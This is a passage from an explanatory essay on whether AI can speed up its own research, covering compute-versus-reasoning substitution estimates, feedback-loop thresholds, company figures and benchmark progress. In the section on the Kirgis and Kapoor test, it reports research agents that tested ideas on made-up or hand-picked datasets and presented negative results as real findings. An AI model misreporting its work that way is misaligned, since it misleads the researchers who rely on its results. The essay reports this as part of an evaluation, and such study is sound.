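The second model measures the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, rather than its raw compute. These experiments became more expensive because the largest models grew faster than chips got cheaper. The estimate of *σ* was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra thinking without extra experiments achieves nothing.

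In a third version, Whitfill and Wu adjusted the price of compute. Better algorithms get more out of each chip, so compute in effect became cheaper even faster than its rental price suggests. This reduced the first estimate to 0.89. Since *ρ* = 1 − 1/*σ*, the three estimates correspond to very different ceilings, again with equal weights:

| What the model counts | *σ* | *ρ* | Most that unlimited thinking could speed up progress |
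|---|---|---|---|
| Raw compute | 2.58 | 0.61 | no ceiling |
| Raw compute, adjusted price | 0.89 | −0.12 | about 320 times |
| Near-frontier experiments | about 0 | minus infinity | not at all |

Even the middle row is imprecise, because the estimate behind it has a standard error of 0.10. Lowering the estimate by one standard error reduces the ceiling to about 14 times today's pace, and raising it by the same amount makes the ceiling too high to matter.

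The value of *σ* also determines whether progress can keep accelerating. In the growth equation with exponent *r*, acceleration continues only if *r* is above 1. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that *λ* is 0.7 and *β* is 0.5, and let *γ* be the weight of compute in research, here two thirds. The conditions that Whitfill and Wu derive for fixed compute then give:

| Substitution | Long-run *r* | Example |
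|---|---|---|
| Easy (*σ* above 1) | 1 − *β* + *λ* | 1.2 |
| Intermediate (*σ* = 1) | 1 − *β* + (1 − *γ*)*λ* | 0.73 |
| Hard (*σ* below 1) | 1 − *β* | 0.5 |

With the same returns to research, progress explodes in the first case and slows down in the other two. But these conditions describe the long run. If the ceiling is 320 times today's pace, progress could speed up a great deal before compute limited it.

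The data aren't good enough to show which row is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. As a result, the number of near-frontier experiments in their data never changes, and they warn that this could make the second model's estimate badly wrong. The ratio is also doubtful, because Epoch AI estimates that about nine times as much compute went to other research as to final training runs that year, though the two figures may divide the work differently. Whitfill and Wu's headcounts also include sales and office staff.

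A better test would be to give randomly chosen research teams more compute, more AI assistance or both, and compare what they discover. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests this but notes that it would be expensive. A cheaper version would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

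### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues also estimated whether AI is already speeding up its own improvement enough to keep the process going without more people or chips. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. Their calculation uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and it works roughly like this:

1. In recent years, research effort has about tripled each year, and so has the efficiency of algorithms, meaning that each year a model of the same ability needs a third as much training compute.
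2. Tripling the efficiency of algorithms adds about seven points to a model's score.
3. To keep algorithms improving at the same rate without more people or chips, those seven points would themselves have to triple the research effort.
4. Each point therefore has to increase research effort by a little over 15%, which Cunningham and colleagues round to 15%.

For comparison, they used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Anthropic's models had gained 16 points since February 2025, when AI hardly helped engineers, so each point had raised productivity by about 9%. To reach the threshold, the engineers would have had to become more than nine times as productive.

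The fourfold figure is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. Technical workers in a separate survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Even a doubling over 16 points is only about 4% per point. Engineers are also only one input into research, so making them faster raises total research effort by less than their own speedup.

The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year, not threefold. With that figure and everything else unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7%, so 9% would be enough to make the loop self-sustaining. Whether the loop is already self-sustaining therefore depends on which published growth rate is right. Whichever rate is right, Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect of each point to be rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more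 than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

Even past the threshold, the pace of improvement in calendar time would also depend on how long each generation takes. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that part of each gain may be lost before it makes research more productive.

Full automation would not settle the question about compute either. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), a model of AI progress, better AI speeds up research by getting more thinking out of the same chips and by taking over more of the tasks that only people could do. The tasks complement each other, so the ones left to people limit how much the rest can contribute. But the model omits limits on compute for experiments by design, so it describes only when AI can replace human thinking.

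### What the companies report

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic wrote that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. The figure is self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. People still supervised the work. Anthropic nevertheless found no sustained twofold acceleration.

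The two findings are consistent. If a quarter of the work became instant and the rest took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only about a third faster. The share of work that Claude leads could rise a lot before the overall pace doubled, especially if the remaining work is waiting for training runs.

Cunningham and colleagues cite two further company figures. Anthropic compared its models' decisions about what to do next in a research project with those of human researchers, and Claude Mythos Preview's decisions were better 64% of the time, up from 50% for its 2025 models. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

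The second figure bears on the compute dispute because chips running an AI programmer can't run experiments at the same time. If OpenAI's managers allocate chips sensibly, they must have thought that more reasoning was worth giving up some experiments. This suggests that compute for experiments was not yet the only thing limiting their progress. But the company did not publish the share itself, and a share that grew a hundredfold from almost nothing may still be small.

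### Two unpublished research questions

The results of an independent test were less favorable. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) obtained the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to the NeurIPS conference but were not yet public. They gave each question to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for running the model, further credit for experiments, and internet access. The researchers who wrote the two original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

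The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving them overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed research directions much like those of the original authors, but tested them on small datasets they had made up or picked by hand, and presented the negative results as real findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. Another run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different surrounding software, failed in nearly all the same ways.

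Both agents used less than half of their budget for running the model and stopped with hours to spare, so lack of compute does not explain these failures. They could have made better observations but chose not to. They lacked judgement about which experiments would answer the question, which is a failure of inference.

The test has obvious weaknesses. It covers only two papers, and the graders knew a machine had written what they were reading and may have preferred their own approach. Kapoor and Narayanan, who had already argued that the need for access to the world slows AI down, co-wrote the paper. To let others judge the test, Kirgis and colleagues published the reviews, as well as the logs and the agent's paper for the question that is now public. They also plan to repeat the test with newer models.

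### Where answers are cheap to check

Kirgis and colleagues contrast their result with results on tasks that a computer can score. Agents have beaten human experts at several of these tasks, such as making a small language model train faster. An agent can try a change, read the score, keep the change if it helped, and repeat this thousands of times.

Mathematics shows how fast AI can progress when answers are easy to check. FrontierMath is a private set of difficult problems made with over 70 mathematicians. Epoch AI said in its *2024 Impact Report* that AI would probably need several years to solve the hardest problems then in the set. When a harder level, Tier 4, appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026, according to the technology outlet QbitAI, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%.

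The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch corrected errors that had affected 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and the revised Tier 4 has 43 problems. The correction can explain only a little of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, the 5% score would have been about 9% on the rest. But the errors show that even an easy check depends on people having written the right answers.

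Other kinds of work take longer to check, as this rough comparison shows:

| Work | Who or what checks it | Time per check | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | a program | seconds | about 5% to 97.6% in 14 months |
| Making a small model train faster | a training run | minutes or hours | agents have beaten experts |
| Fixing other people's software | its maintainers | hours or days | maintainers would reject almost half of the fixes that pass automatic tests |
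| Answering an open research question | expert reviewers | days | two papers out of two rejected |
| Developing a drug | patients in trials | years | one company reports a 25% saving in time on one drug candidate |

Slow checks are often unreliable as well. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on roughly a quarter of the decisions, and a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. An agent that learned from such decisions would need many more of them than one that learned from correct answers.

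Much scientific work also requires more than finding an answer. Epoch AI reviewed 14 typical tasks of a medical scientist, such as preparing tissue samples and applying for grants, and judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only six. Only one of those six was among the five most important tasks.

### Other explanations for the pattern

Mathematics and programming have other things in common besides being easy to check. People have published enormous amounts of both, which is the difference from other fields that Reed emphasises. AI companies employ many people who can judge the results and want to use the tools themselves. Mistakes during practice harm nobody. Progress is also easier to notice where a test already exists, so models may have become much better at negotiating, for example, without any score that shows it.

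The hidden-rule games of ARC-AGI-3 help to separate these explanations. Success at them is easy to check, but nobody had written guides to the private ones. Scores on the private games still rose from under 1% to 62.7% in about six months, so plentiful text on the exact task is evidently not necessary. Practice on similar games may have been necessary, but companies can generate that themselves because success is easy to check.

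In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, however, a shortage of feedback was not the main problem. They told the agents to get reviews of their drafts from other AI systems. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds, and the AI reviews included many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents therefore had a quick and fairly accurate check, but they mostly responded by adding caveats to their findings instead of changing their approach. A shortage of feedback could still be the underlying problem, if models handle criticism badly because companies have had no cheap way to train them on whole research projects.

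### Do the gains carry over?

If models improve only at what a computer can check, AI research could accelerate without much effect on other work. Cunningham and colleagues model this by separating the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad abilities that most of the economy needs. In their model, only the narrow abilities feed back into AI research, so algorithms could improve faster and faster while the broad abilities improved slowly, for instance because the data for them were missing.

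The narrow loop could also stall on its own. By Amdahl's argument, if AI can improve only one of two training steps that each use half of the compute, it can never cut total compute by more than half. Some parts also have a natural limit. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect temporary "growth spurts", with the largest gains where results are easiest to check. They expect larger gains from making trained models run faster, for example, than from designing new kinds of model.

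Data may be a limit of this sort. Cunningham and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that most progress credited to algorithms is really progress in data. As with the gains discussed earlier, it matters whether the better data came from new observations or from inference. Cunningham and colleagues think that better filtering of old text gives a one-time gain. They think companies may be able to keep adding practice tasks, which AI systems could help design.

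A better learning method would be the most important way for gains to carry over. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system trained only to raise its scores might discover an algorithm that learns from very little experience and keeps learning while people use it. Such an algorithm would still need real examples from lawyers, customers and patients, but perhaps only a few from each.
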